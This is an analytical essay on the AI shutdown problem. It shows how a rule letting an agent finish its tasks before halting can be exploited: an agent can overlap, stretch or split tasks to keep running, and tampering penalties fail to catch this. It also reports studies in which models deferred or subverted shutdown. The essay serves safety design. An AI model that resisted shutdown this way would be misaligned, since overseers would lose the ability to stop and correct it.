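# Why letting an agent finish its tasks before it shuts down can keep it running indefinitely

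## The shutdown problem and the case for letting an agent finish first

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable AI agent that stops when an authorised person tells it to, and that does nothing beforehand to make this instruction more or less likely. The simplest models treat stopping as instantaneous, but a designer may want the agent to finish its current tasks first, since a half-finished job can do more harm than a finished one. If the agent decides when its tasks begin, and achieves its goals better by continuing to run, it gains from starting each new task before the last one ends. It then always has an unfinished task, so it never shuts down.

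The *shutdown request* is the button press or message that an authorised person uses to tell the agent to shut down. The *halt* is the moment the agent stops acting, and the *grace period* is the time between the request and the halt.

### Why running serves most goals

An agent, in this literature, is a system that observes its surroundings, compares the actions open to it and picks one for the sake of some goal. A program that receives the instruction to book a trip, searches for flights, compares prices and pays for a ticket is an agent in this sense. Theorists usually describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher where the outcome fulfils the goal better. The agent seldom knows for certain what an action will bring about, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is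 the action's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, p(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the utility function. An expected-utility maximiser takes whichever action has the highest total. Saying that such an agent "prefers" one thing to another means only that the first gives a higher total, not that the agent has feelings.

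Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the standard example of an agent whose goal is to bring someone coffee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivered cup is worth 1 and no cup is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches the agent off on the way, and if nobody does, it delivers the coffee 95% of the time. Setting off at once has an expected utility of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the agent can first disable its off switch, and the short delay lowers its success rate to 94%, that plan has an expected utility of 0.94. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch. Survival is not part of its goal, but it cannot deliver coffee while it is off.

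*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that, for almost any utility function, an agent can achieve higher utility by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation, help with a very wide range of final goals.

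Some philosophers dispute how widely this argument applies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying on may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences, so whether it serves the agent's goals overall depends on what they are and how the agent weighs them. He also cites work that questions whether artificial agents are goal-maximisers at all. These objections count against the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown. The problem with unfinished tasks does not depend on that claim, because it arises for any agent that scores higher by running and controls its own schedule, however rare such agents are.

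### The problem as posed in 2015

A simple program is easy to stop with code that ends it at the press of a button. Soares and colleagues, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, say the trouble starts when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider other options. It might disable the shutdown code, block access to the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build new agents that have no button. The researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, and they study the shutdown button as a small, formal case of making an agent corrigible. They did not expect anyone to fit real machines with such buttons.

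Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes one more action. Two utility functions enter the picture. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want from the agent's ordinary work. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The programmers have to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions:

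1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination applies U_N while the button is unpressed and U_S once someone has pressed it. This meets the first condition but can fail the next two, because the agent steers towards whichever case offers more points. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10 points and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of its work by 1 point. The table gives the expected utility of each option for three different rewards for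 shutting down, again with invented numbers.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

With a shutdown reward of 4, the agent gives up some reward to keep people away from the button. With a reward of 20, it gives up some to get them to press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to provoke someone into pressing it. The agent leaves the button alone only when shutting down and carrying on are worth the same to it. That balance is easy to set in the table, but in a working agent the value of carrying on changes all the time, and an agent that starts out balanced and then has a stroke of luck gains a reason to avoid shutdown. Utility indifference, a design that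 compensates the agent so that it expects the same value either way, was the most developed fix available, but Soares and colleagues concluded that it still did not meet all five conditions.

Soares and colleagues thought poorly of another tempting fix, which is to penalize the agent for interfering with the button. The penalty has to define interference, and the agent still has an incentive to interfere, so it has a reason to look for conduct that achieves the same end but falls outside the definition. It could do this by keeping a task permanently unfinished, without touching the button, deceiving anyone or disabling anything.

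Later authors have shortened the list. Thorstad reports that Elliott Thornley (2024) requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with a shutdown request of any form. He also ties the requirement to stated circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between situations.

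None of these statements specifies how long the agent may take to shut down. The 2015 model cannot represent a delay, because the agent has exactly one action left after the button is pressed, and in the basic version that action either counts as a shutdown or does not. In a footnote, the 2015 paper acknowledges that it is unrealistic to suppose that the programmers already have a specification of U_S, because safe shutdown is hard to define.

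### Why anyone would allow a delay

Near its end, *Corrigibility* explains why it can be hard to specify how an agent should shut down. An agent that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. But if the agent has begun to put up a building, letting go of its heavy machinery as soon as the request arrives may endanger people nearby, while having to take down everything it has started would keep parts of it active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues do not choose between these options, but they warn that a policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials before it stops is open to what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the letter of an instruction and defeats its purpose. A rule that lets the agent finish its work seems open to the same danger, since it too gives the agent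 something to do after the request, and how much depends on the rule's wording.

Arbital describes the desired behaviour as the agent safely suspending itself to disk and "possibly" also safely aborting plans in progress. A companion entry, *Shutdown utility function*, separates these two demands. The basic one is a function that makes a generally intelligent agent "just switch yourself off and do nothing else". Even this is hard to specify. A function that rates all outcomes equally would not switch the agent off, because it leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, and its internal processes might keep running. A function that rewards staying off might lead the agent to build a second system to guard against even a remote chance of reactivation. The more ambitious demand is an "abort utility function", which would reward calling off all earlier plans with little impact on the world and then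 suspending the agent with its log files intact. The entry recommends solving the basic version first.

Aborting a plan and finishing it both take time after a shutdown request, but finishing usually takes longer. On the building site, aborting might mean lowering the load, securing the scaffolding and leaving the walls at half height, while finishing means putting the roof on. Finishing also consists of exactly the work that U_N already rewards, so an agent with permission to finish continues its normal work after the request.

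Agents that work only in software can need a delay too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that have delegated work to other agents, scheduled actions for later or launched programs that keep running on their own. Stopping such an agent may leave all of this going. It can even trigger new activity, for instance if a program is set to start a task when a regular signal from the agent stops. Someone has to disable that task first, and if a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes assigning this work to a separate shutdown controller, which consults the evaluation environment's records of what each agent has started, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. The delay is therefore used to cancel work, and the agent does not manage it. A drawback of taking the decision away from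 the agent is that the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks as well where the records have gaps.

European law also recognises that a stop may need to be orderly. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article sets no time limit and does not mention completing tasks. A system can reach a safe state well before it finishes its job. For example, a crane is safe once its load is on the ground, even if the wall it is helping to build is unfinished. The wording therefore supports a grace period long enough to reach a safe state, but gives no evident support for extending that period until the system finishes its tasks.

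The clearest statement of the reason for avoiding half-done work is in Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the intended values and behaviour of its Claude models. They compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation that raises doubts rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise ideally raise its concerns before it takes on a task, because incomplete actions can sometimes cause more harm than either finishing or never starting. This passage concerns Claude's own doubts about a task, but when Anthropic makes a genuine request to pause or stop, Claude should comply, and voice any disagreement rather than ignore the instruction. Askell and Carlsmith hold that stopping is "rarely going to be harmful" and that the ability to call for it is an important safety mechanism.

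The strength of the case for a delay therefore depends on the kind of work. A model drafting a letter can usually stop mid-sentence and lose only the letter, but an agent holding a steel beam in the air can't stop safely if nobody else can take the controls. A designer of the second kind of agent might well adopt a *finish-before-halting clause*, a rule that lets the agent complete its current work after a shutdown request before it halts.

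A clause that lets an agent finish its open tasks before shutting down looks harmless when the work has an obvious end. If the agent runs one crane and needs four minutes to set down the beam, the grace period is four minutes. But if it runs two cranes and decides when each one lifts, it can start a new lift with one crane before the other has set down its beam, and keep alternating. Each lift is an *open task*, meaning one the agent has started but not completed. If the clause covers whatever is open at the time, the agent can always have a beam in the air and therefore a sound reason to wait. Present-day models already give unfinished work as a reason for putting off a shutdown. In one test run in *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, the model Kimi verified the shutdown request and still deferred it. A person who lets an agent finish its current work has some amount of work in mind, but an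 agent that decides when to start new tasks can keep adding to that amount.

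## What the clause can mean and when it guarantees a halt

A finish-before-halting clause has to pick out the moment when the agent halts. Suppose an agent copies large archives from one data centre to another, and each copy is a task. If the shutdown request arrives at time R, the plainest version of the clause puts the halt at time H, where

H = the first moment, at or after R, when no task is open

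The grace period is H − R. If the agent is idle at R, it halts immediately. If it has one copy in progress and starts no other task, it halts when that copy is complete. But if every moment after R falls within some task, H does not exist, and the agent can run forever without violating the clause.

A simple schedule has this effect. Each copy takes ten hours, and the agent starts a new one two hours before the previous one ends. The shutdown request arrives at hour 5.

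```
Hour     0         10        20        30        40
Task 1   ==========
Task 2           ==========
Task 3                   ==========
Task 4                           ==========
Task 5                                   ==========
Request       ^
```

Task 1 ends at hour 10, but Task 2 has been open since hour 8. Task 2 ends at hour 18, but Task 3 has been open since hour 16, and the pattern continues for as long as there are archives to copy. No task runs late. The agent always has at least one task open because it starts a new task before the last open one ends, which is called *overlap*. The tasks here overlap by two hours, but one minute would be enough to leave no gap.

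### Four things the wording leaves open

A phrase like "finish your current work" leaves out details that determine whether the clause permits this schedule, including what "current" means. If it refers to the moment of the request, the task list is fixed at hour 5 with only Task 1 on it, and the agent halts at hour 10. If it refers to whatever is open when the agent checks, Task 2 is current at hour 10 and Task 3 at hour 18.

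The designer also has to say whether the agent may start new tasks after the request. If it may not, the meaning of "current" doesn't matter, because nothing can join the list and the agent halts at hour 10 either way. If the list is frozen but new tasks may start, the agent still halts at hour 10, but it is then two hours into Task 2, so the clause causes the half-finished work it was meant to prevent. A designer who freezes the list therefore has good reason to forbid new tasks too.

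Someone must then decide what a task is and when it is complete. A copying job has a clear end, but "keep the archives in good order" has none, and an agent that draws its own boundaries could treat that as one task, open since its first day. Tasks can also be defined too narrowly. *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, by Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, studies how to replace one part of a software system while the rest keeps running. In its example, an authentication component issues a security token at the start of a session and verifies the same token later. The component is idle in between, but if engineers replaced it then with a version that used different encryption, the verification would fail. An agent whose tasks were single actions could likewise halt between two steps of an unfinished job. Defining tasks more widely avoids this but makes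 the wait for a halt longer.

Finally, the clause may include a time limit. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents shutdown as a set of "safe states" that an agent can't leave once it has entered one. The modeller chooses which states count as safe, and one of the paper's examples counts only those in which the agent has shut down within five minutes of deployment. A clause could impose a similar limit, measured from the shutdown request. The agent would then halt by the deadline whatever it was doing, which might leave a corrupted archive.

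The table shows what follows from different combinations. It assumes that no copy takes more than ten hours, and that someone other than the agent decides what counts as a copy unless otherwise noted.

| Reading of the clause | Does it guarantee a halt? | Latest possible halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any open task counts, and new tasks may start | No | None |
| Any open task counts, but no new task may start after the request | Yes | 10 hours after the request |
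| Only tasks open at the request count, and new tasks may start | Yes, but it may interrupt newer tasks | 10 hours after the request |
| Only tasks open at the request count, but the agent decides when each is complete | No | None |
| Any open task counts and new tasks may start, with a two-hour limit | Yes, but it may interrupt any task | 2 hours after the request |

### What makes the halt certain

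Without a time limit, the agent is guaranteed to halt if the list freezes at the request and no task can last longer than some fixed length L. Every task on the list started at or before R, so it ends no later than R + L. The agent halts when the last of them ends, so the grace period equals the longest time that any task on the list still has to run, which is at most L. If the list holds one copy with five hours left and another with nine, the agent halts after nine hours.

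Neither condition is enough by itself. In the timeline, every task takes at most ten hours, but the agent never halts because its list isn't frozen. With a frozen list and no maximum, one task can last a year or forever. If every task on a frozen list is sure to end but has no maximum length, the agent is certain to halt, but nobody can say in advance when.

A maximum is also hard to check by inspecting a task before it starts. In one of their proofs, Baresi and colleagues rely on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They avoid this difficulty by defining a transaction as a series of actions that accomplishes a task and "completes in bounded time". An agent's designer would have to make that assumption true, for example by accepting only kinds of task with a known maximum or by cutting off any task that exceeds the maximum.

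The Linux operating system contains a working example of a frozen list. *What is RCU?*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how an updater replaces data that many readers may be using. The updater first removes the pointers to the old data, then waits only for the readers already running before it frees the memory. In the documentation's example, one reader is running when the updater begins to wait, and a second starts during the wait. The updater goes ahead after the first reader finishes, while the second is still at work. Programmers call this wait a grace period too. It can continue briefly after the last listed reader finishes, because the updater may not resume immediately.

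The second reader is safe because it started after the updater had removed the pointers, so it could not reach the old data. An agent's later tasks are not protected in this way, because the halt stops the whole agent, including any tasks it began after the request. A ban on new tasks therefore matters more for an agent than for the kernel.

A guaranteed halt may still be slow. Baresi and colleagues discuss an older method by Kramer and Magee, which allows a component to be replaced only after every transaction that might need it has finished, and blocks new ones in the meantime. They accept that the method is safe, but warn that it can significantly delay an update and disrupt the service during the wait.

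### Stretching, splitting and refusing

Overlap is one of several ways an agent can keep running after a request, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others. An agent *stretches* a task when it makes the task last longer than necessary, perhaps by repeatedly checking a finished copy. Soares and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a footnote, where an agent that had to preserve its ability to shut down no matter what might waste valuable resources "verifying and reverifying" that it could. A frozen list prevents overlap but not stretching, because the stretched task is already on the list. With a maximum task length, the agent can't stretch a task indefinitely, but it can still overlap tasks.

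*Splitting* one job into several tasks can bring the halt forward. If the agent divides a hundred-hour job into ten equal pieces and does them one at a time, with a pause after each, it reaches a gap within ten hours. Splitting becomes a loophole when permission to finish passes from one piece to the next. Each piece then stays within the ten-hour maximum, but if the frozen list contains the whole job, the agent may run for up to a hundred hours. The Linux kernel documentation has a comparable rule that a reader may not carry a reference to the protected data from one reading session into the next.

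An agent *refuses* the request if it ignores it, disables the mechanism behind it or only appears to comply. Gunter and colleagues call the last of these "playing dead", where the agent enters a state very close to a safe one but can leave it again. Unlike refusal, overlap does not break the clause under its loosest reading. An inspector who visited the overlapping agent at any hour would find a real copy in progress and on schedule, and the agent could truthfully report that it was finishing its current work.

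### Writer starvation

Programmers have known of a problem with the same structure since at least 1971. It arises when several processes share data, such as a table of free seats on a flight. Any number of processes can read the table at once, but a process that changes it must have it to itself, since a reader might otherwise see a half-made change. *Concurrent Control with "Readers" and "Writers"* (Courtois, Heymans and Parnas, 1971) describes two ways of managing access, one that favours readers and one that favours writers.

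The version that favours readers never makes a reader wait just because a writer is waiting. It uses a counter and a lock. Each reader adds 1 to the counter on entering and subtracts 1 on leaving. The reader that raises the counter from 0 to 1 takes the lock, and the reader that brings the counter back to 0 releases the lock. Readers that come and go in between don't use the lock. A writer can enter only when it holds the lock, so it must wait until the counter reaches 0.

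Now suppose each reader stays for ten seconds and a new one arrives two seconds before the last one leaves. A writer arrives at second 5. The counter keeps alternating between 1 and 2 and never reaches 0. Courtois and colleagues recognised that under these rules a writer could wait indefinitely while readers kept arriving. Computer scientists call this *starvation*. The timeline of ten-hour copies follows the same pattern, with tasks as the readers, the shutdown as the writer, and the number of open tasks as the counter.

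Their other version gives priority to writers. Once a writer is waiting, every reader that arrives later must wait too, so the writer waits only for the readers already inside. This corresponds to a ban on new tasks after the shutdown request. The drawback in computing is that a stream of writers can now keep readers out indefinitely, but this hardly matters for an agent, because a single shutdown request is enough. In *On the "readers and writers" problem*, a later recollection of the work, Courtois points out that one reader, but no more than one, can still get in ahead of a writer. Similarly, an agent might start a task just before it registers the request, which would extend the delay by at most the length of that task.

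The same difficulty arose when engineers began to replace parts of running software. *An Architectural Approach to Ensure Globally Consistent Dynamic Reconfiguration of Component-Based Systems*, by Ghafari, Jamshidi and colleagues, describes a component that serves two interleaving transactions, X and Y, which repeat for ever. If engineers wait for a moment when neither transaction needs the component, they may wait for ever. In the proposed method, a separate controller time-stamps each transaction when it starts. The old component serves only those earlier transactions that have already used it, a new version serves the rest, and the old one leaves the system once its share is done. The time stamps create a frozen list of work for the old component, which doesn't write the list itself. An agent that is shutting down could use the same arrangement if another agent or a person could take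 over the new tasks.

The comparison is imperfect because readers are usually separate processes with no information about one another, and none of them benefits from keeping a writer out. The agent starts all of its own tasks, has received the shutdown request, and may have a reason to avoid a gap between tasks. But the readers example shows that starvation can happen without such a reason.

### How long overlap lasts by chance

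Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to calculate how long an agent stays busy when it isn't trying to stay busy. The relevant model is the infinite-server queue, in which customers arrive at random, find a free server immediately, and leave when their service is complete. If the customers are tasks, the model describes an agent that starts tasks at random times and can run any number of them in parallel. A busy spell begins when the agent starts a task with no others open, and ends when it next has no open tasks.

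Let r be the average number of tasks that start per hour and s the average length of a task in hours. The average busy spell, which Ferreira (2025), in *M|D|∞ Queue Busy Period and Busy Cycle Distributions Computational Calculus*, gives in slightly different symbols, is

average busy spell = (e^(rs) − 1) / r

where e is about 2.718. The formula is easy to derive. On average rs tasks are open at any one time, and with random starts the chance that none is open is e^(−rs). After each busy spell, the agent waits 1/r hours on average for the next task to start. If these gaps average 1/r hours and make up a share e^(−rs) of all time, then one busy spell and one gap together must average e^(rs)/r hours. Subtracting the gap leaves the formula.

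Because rs is in the exponent, busy spells grow very quickly as tasks get longer. At one task an hour, five-hour tasks give an average spell of about 147 hours, or six days. Ten-hour tasks give about 22,000 hours, or two and a half years. Ferreira notes that the mean is the only feature of the task lengths that affects this average, so a mixture of short and long tasks with a mean of ten hours gives the same result.

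A shutdown request usually arrives partway through a busy spell, but the average wait is still nearly as long as the average spell, because long spells take up more time and a request is more likely to land in one. For tasks of fixed length, Ferreira's formulas for the mean and the variance imply that the average wait after a request at a random moment is exactly one task length shorter than the average busy spell. The table compares this wait with the average wait under a frozen list, again at one task an hour.

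| Length of each task | Average busy spell | Average wait if any open task counts | Average wait with a frozen list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.7 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.4 hours |
| 2 hours | 6.4 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 5 hours | 147 hours | 142 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 10 hours | 22,025 hours | 22,015 hours | 9.0 hours |

With a frozen list, the agent waits only for the newest task that was open when the shutdown request arrived. That task started about an hour earlier on average, so a ten-hour task has about nine hours left. The wording of the clause therefore determines whether the same agent, with the same workload, halts the same day or in two and a half years.

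*QUEUE, with Poisson arrivals, constant service time and infinite servers, BUSY PERIOD* (2021) reports that when rs is above 10, the length of a busy spell approximately follows an exponential distribution, in which the time already spent gives no information about the time remaining. The ten-hour case is right at that threshold, and an overseer who had already waited a year should still expect to wait about two and a half more years.

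These figures depend on assumptions that real work may not fit. The model assumes that the agent starts tasks at a steady rate day and night, regardless of how many are open, and has unlimited capacity. An agent that receives no work at weekends will probably halt on the first Saturday. Regular starts have the opposite effect. If tasks are scheduled to start every hour and each takes longer than an hour, at least one is always open, and the agent keeps running for as long as the schedule continues.

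A long grace period is therefore weak evidence that an agent is trying to avoid the halt. An overseer can learn more from lightly loaded agents. If an agent starts a one-hour task about once an hour, at random, its busy spells last under two hours on average, so chance would be a poor explanation for a whole week without a gap after a request. The overseer could also check the start times, because random starts can fall anywhere, while an agent that overlaps its tasks on purpose always has to start a new one before the last open one ends.

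## Why overlapping tasks pays for an agent that prefers to keep running

The agent in the queueing model stays busy by accident. An agent that plans its own work may also have a reason to stay busy. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. The agent values things that it can get only while it is running.
2. It halts only when no task is open.
3. It controls when its tasks start.
4. It expects that a shutdown request may come.
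5. Overlap costs it less than the work that overlap can be expected to protect.

If all five hold, overlap has the higher expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser will keep it up indefinitely.

The opening premise is that the agent is *shutdown-averse*, meaning that it prefers outcomes in which it keeps running to outcomes in which someone shuts it down. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Such an agent has something to lose from being shut down, because it can't discover anything afterward. An agent that cared only about the archive it was copying would have nothing to lose once the copy was complete.

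The halting rule comes from the loosest reading of the finish-before-halting clause, and it doesn't hold if somebody can cut the power. The agent also can't control when its tasks start if a person or a separate program assigns them. Finally, the agent must have at least a faint expectation of a shutdown request. Thornley mentions MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which almost certainly has no information about the possibility of shutdown, so its goals, whatever they are, give it no reason to arrange its work around a request.

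### When overlap is worth its cost

The premise about cost can be turned into a test. Suppose the agent is partway through a task and has to decide whether to leave a gap after it. It can't tell whether a request is waiting until it reaches the gap. Let p be the chance that one is, and V the value of all the work the agent would do if it carried on. Let C be the total cost of overlapping from now on, for example in extra computing or slower work. If halting is worth nothing to the agent and no later request is possible, its options are worth

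leave a gap: (1 − p) × V

overlap: V − C

Overlap pays when V − C is greater than (1 − p) × V, which simplifies to

p × V > C

Suppose an agent expects 200 points from future work and puts the chance of a shutdown request at 5%. It loses 10 points on average by leaving a gap between tasks, so it will overlap them if doing so loses it 4 points. If the chance were 1%, the average loss from a gap would be only 2 points, and the agent would not overlap the tasks.

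V covers everything the agent would do after the gap, because a halt ends all of it. Even a small chance of a request can therefore justify overlapping when the agent loses a lot by doing so. But a request doesn't lapse while the agent is busy, so an agent that overlaps once and then leaves a gap gains only one more task. To protect all of its future work, it has to keep overlapping, and C includes everything it loses by doing that.

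Soares and colleagues proved a theorem with a similar inequality. It concerns a costly act, such as deceiving the programmers, that makes a button press less likely. The agent prefers the act when

(drop in the chance of a press) × (value of carrying on after the act − reward for shutting down) > (cost of the act) × (chance of no press without it)

The cost is multiplied by a probability because in the model the agent bears it only if nobody presses the button. In the earlier table of button choices, with a shutdown reward of 4, the left side is 0.4 × (9 − 4) = 2 and the right side is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is what the agent gains by making a press unlikely.

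Two refinements carry over to overlap. If the agent gets some reward for halting, we subtract that reward from V. If overlap protects the agent only partly, perhaps because an impatient overseer might shut it down anyway, p becomes the amount by which overlap lowers the chance of a halt.

### Before or after the request

An agent can start overlapping tasks only when a shutdown request arrives, or it can keep a task open at all times in case one comes. Once the request has arrived, p is 1 and the test becomes V > C, so overlapping is worthwhile whenever the extra work is worth more than what the agent gives up to do it. Overlapping in advance is harder to justify, because the agent gives something up every day for a request that may never come.

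If the clause lets new tasks start after a request, the agent usually doesn't need to prepare. Preparing still helps if a request might arrive while the agent is idle, because the agent would then have to halt immediately. It also helps if the agent learns of requests too late to start another task. The table shows what the agent can gain under each reading of the clause.

| Reading of the clause | Gain from overlapping after the request | Gain from keeping a task open in advance |
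|---|---|---|
| Any open task counts, and new tasks may start | The agent can run indefinitely | A request never finds the agent idle |
| Any open task counts, but no new task may start after the request | None | At most the length of one task |
| Only tasks open at the request count, and new tasks may start | Only what an interrupted task is worth | At most the length of one task |
| Any open task counts and new tasks may start, with a two-hour limit | At most two hours of work | At most two hours of work |

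If an agent can't start new tasks after a shutdown request, it gains little by overlapping them. The agent that copies archives takes ten hours per copy. If it works without pauses, one copy at a time, a request at a random moment finds it with five hours left on average. Starting each copy two hours early raises the average to six hours, and starting a new copy every hour raises it to nine and a half. The agent would gain much more by having a hundred-hour job open when the request came. A ban on new tasks therefore gives the agent an incentive to choose long tasks, and the maximum task length matters more than the number of tasks.

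*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a ban of this kind in working software. A harness is the program that runs an AI model's commands and returns the results to it. Once this harness accepts a stop, it starts no more tools and sends the model no more requests, so the agent can't start a new task that overlaps with one still running. A command already in progress can still keep running. In three trials in one mode, the researchers interrupted a command that took 30 seconds. Each time, the harness immediately reported that the command had "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end, and the process exited only after about 30 seconds. Nothing suggests that the model planned this, but it shows that under a ban, anything the agent started before the stop may continue.

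### A worked example

In an invented example, each task takes ten steps and earns 1 point per step. The agent checks for shutdown requests only in the gaps between tasks. These gaps take no time, and at each one there is a 10% chance that a request is waiting. If a request is waiting, the agent halts and earns nothing more.

An agent that works on one task at a time earns a full point per step until it halts. If it overlaps its tasks, it earns only 0.9 points per step because handling two at once slows it down, but it never reaches a gap between tasks and so never halts.

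Which does better depends on how much the agent cares about later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. A point is worth 1 now, γ at the next step, and γ² at the step after that. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent.

One complete task is worth

T = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

After a task, the agent that works on one at a time has a 90% chance of being able to continue, and it is then in the same position as at the start, ten steps later. Its total value therefore satisfies

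V_one = T + 0.9 × γ¹⁰ × V_one

which gives

V_one = T / (1 − 0.9 × γ¹⁰)

The overlapping agent earns 0.9 points at every step for ever, so

V_overlap = 0.9 / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | γ¹⁰ | Value of one task | One task at a time | Overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 9.56 | 51.4 | **90.0** |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 6.51 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

The patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, overlaps its tasks, but the impatient one, with a discount factor of 0.9, doesn't. The patient agent would get 100 points if it worked at full speed and never had to halt. The risk of halting takes away 48.6 of those points on average, while overlapping takes away 10. For the impatient agent, uninterrupted work is worth only 10 points. The risk of halting takes away about 0.5 of them, and overlapping takes away 1. This is the test p × V > C again, with the chance of a halt multiplied by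 the value lost at each gap and the results added up.

The break-even point comes from setting V_one equal to V_overlap and multiplying both sides by 1 − γ:

(1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9 × γ¹⁰) = 0.9

This gives γ¹⁰ = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.526, so γ ≈ 0.938. An agent with that discount factor values a point half as much after a wait of about eleven steps, roughly the length of one task. A more patient agent does better by overlapping tasks.

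More generally, if overlap reduces the agent's earnings by a fraction c and the chance of a request at each gap is q, overlap breaks even when γ¹⁰ = c / (c + q − cq).

| Earnings lost to overlap | Chance of a request at each gap | Break-even discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.788 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.938 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.991 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.991 |

A sufficiently patient agent would give up half its output to avoid gaps between tasks. Thornley proves more generally that the more patient a shutdown-averse agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to prevent a later shutdown. He also points out that making agents impatient makes them less useful. An agent that places little value on rewards more than a task away will do badly at any project that takes longer.

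Impatience is also a weaker safeguard than the example suggests. Suppose the agent learns of a request as soon as it arrives and may still start new tasks. It can then work at full speed, one task at a time, and start overlapping tasks only after the request arrives. At a discount factor of 0.99, this plan is worth about 95 points, more than overlapping from the start. At 0.9, it is worth about 9.9 points, compared with 9.5 for halting when asked. The impatient agent won't overlap tasks in advance, but it will once the request has come, because it would earn nothing more by halting.

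The example assumes that overlap always keeps the agent running, but in practice people may lose patience and cut the power. Suppose the chance of this is the same during each of the overlapping agent's ten-step tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, overlap still does better as long as that chance is below about 7.9%, which is close to the 10% risk of a halt that the agent faces at each gap if it doesn't overlap. The assumption of endless work matters less, because at the same discount factor everything after the first fifty tasks contributes under 1% of the total.

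### Why penalties for tampering miss it

In the worked example, a penalty for interfering with the shutdown mechanism does not deter the agent from overlapping tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would get 100 points by disabling the mechanism and working at full speed forever. A penalty of 50 points reduces this to 50, slightly less than the 51 it would get by working on one task at a time and halting when asked. But it would still get 90 by overlapping tasks. Raising the penalty to a thousand points would not change that, because an agent that overlaps tasks never touches the mechanism.

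Overlap also doesn't fit the usual definition of preventing shutdown. In Thornley's model, an agent tries to prevent shutdown by choosing an action that lowers the chance that someone presses the button. Overlap doesn't change that chance, only what happens after the press. Like the 2015 model, Thornley's doesn't allow for a delay between the press and the shutdown.

Training an agent to avoid tampering may not help either. Thornley imagines developers who reward an agent for leaving people's access to the button alone. He warns that the agent might learn to avoid only the specific methods they trained against. He also thinks a general aversion would be hard to confirm, partly because no simple formula determines what counts as manipulating the button. Even an agent that had learned such an aversion could still overlap its tasks, since that doesn't involve manipulating the button.

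Overlapping tasks is harder to detect than tampering with a shutdown mechanism. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, and an inspector can look for a disabled script. But if a loosely worded clause lets an agent finish its tasks before it shuts down, overlapping them breaks no rule and looks like diligence. Resistance can look like work even when the agent is plainly required to stop. In *ShutdownMod*'s benchmark tests, most responses that failed to comply issued the next command for the task, without asking for a delay or refusing.

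Delay can be an ordinary move in much simpler settings too. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to collect coins on small grids where entering a certain cell postpones the end of the run. In their example grid, the run lasts four steps by default and eight if the agent enters that cell, and the best coin is worth collecting only on the longer run. An agent that simply maximised its coins would always enter the cell, using the same kind of move it uses to reach coins.

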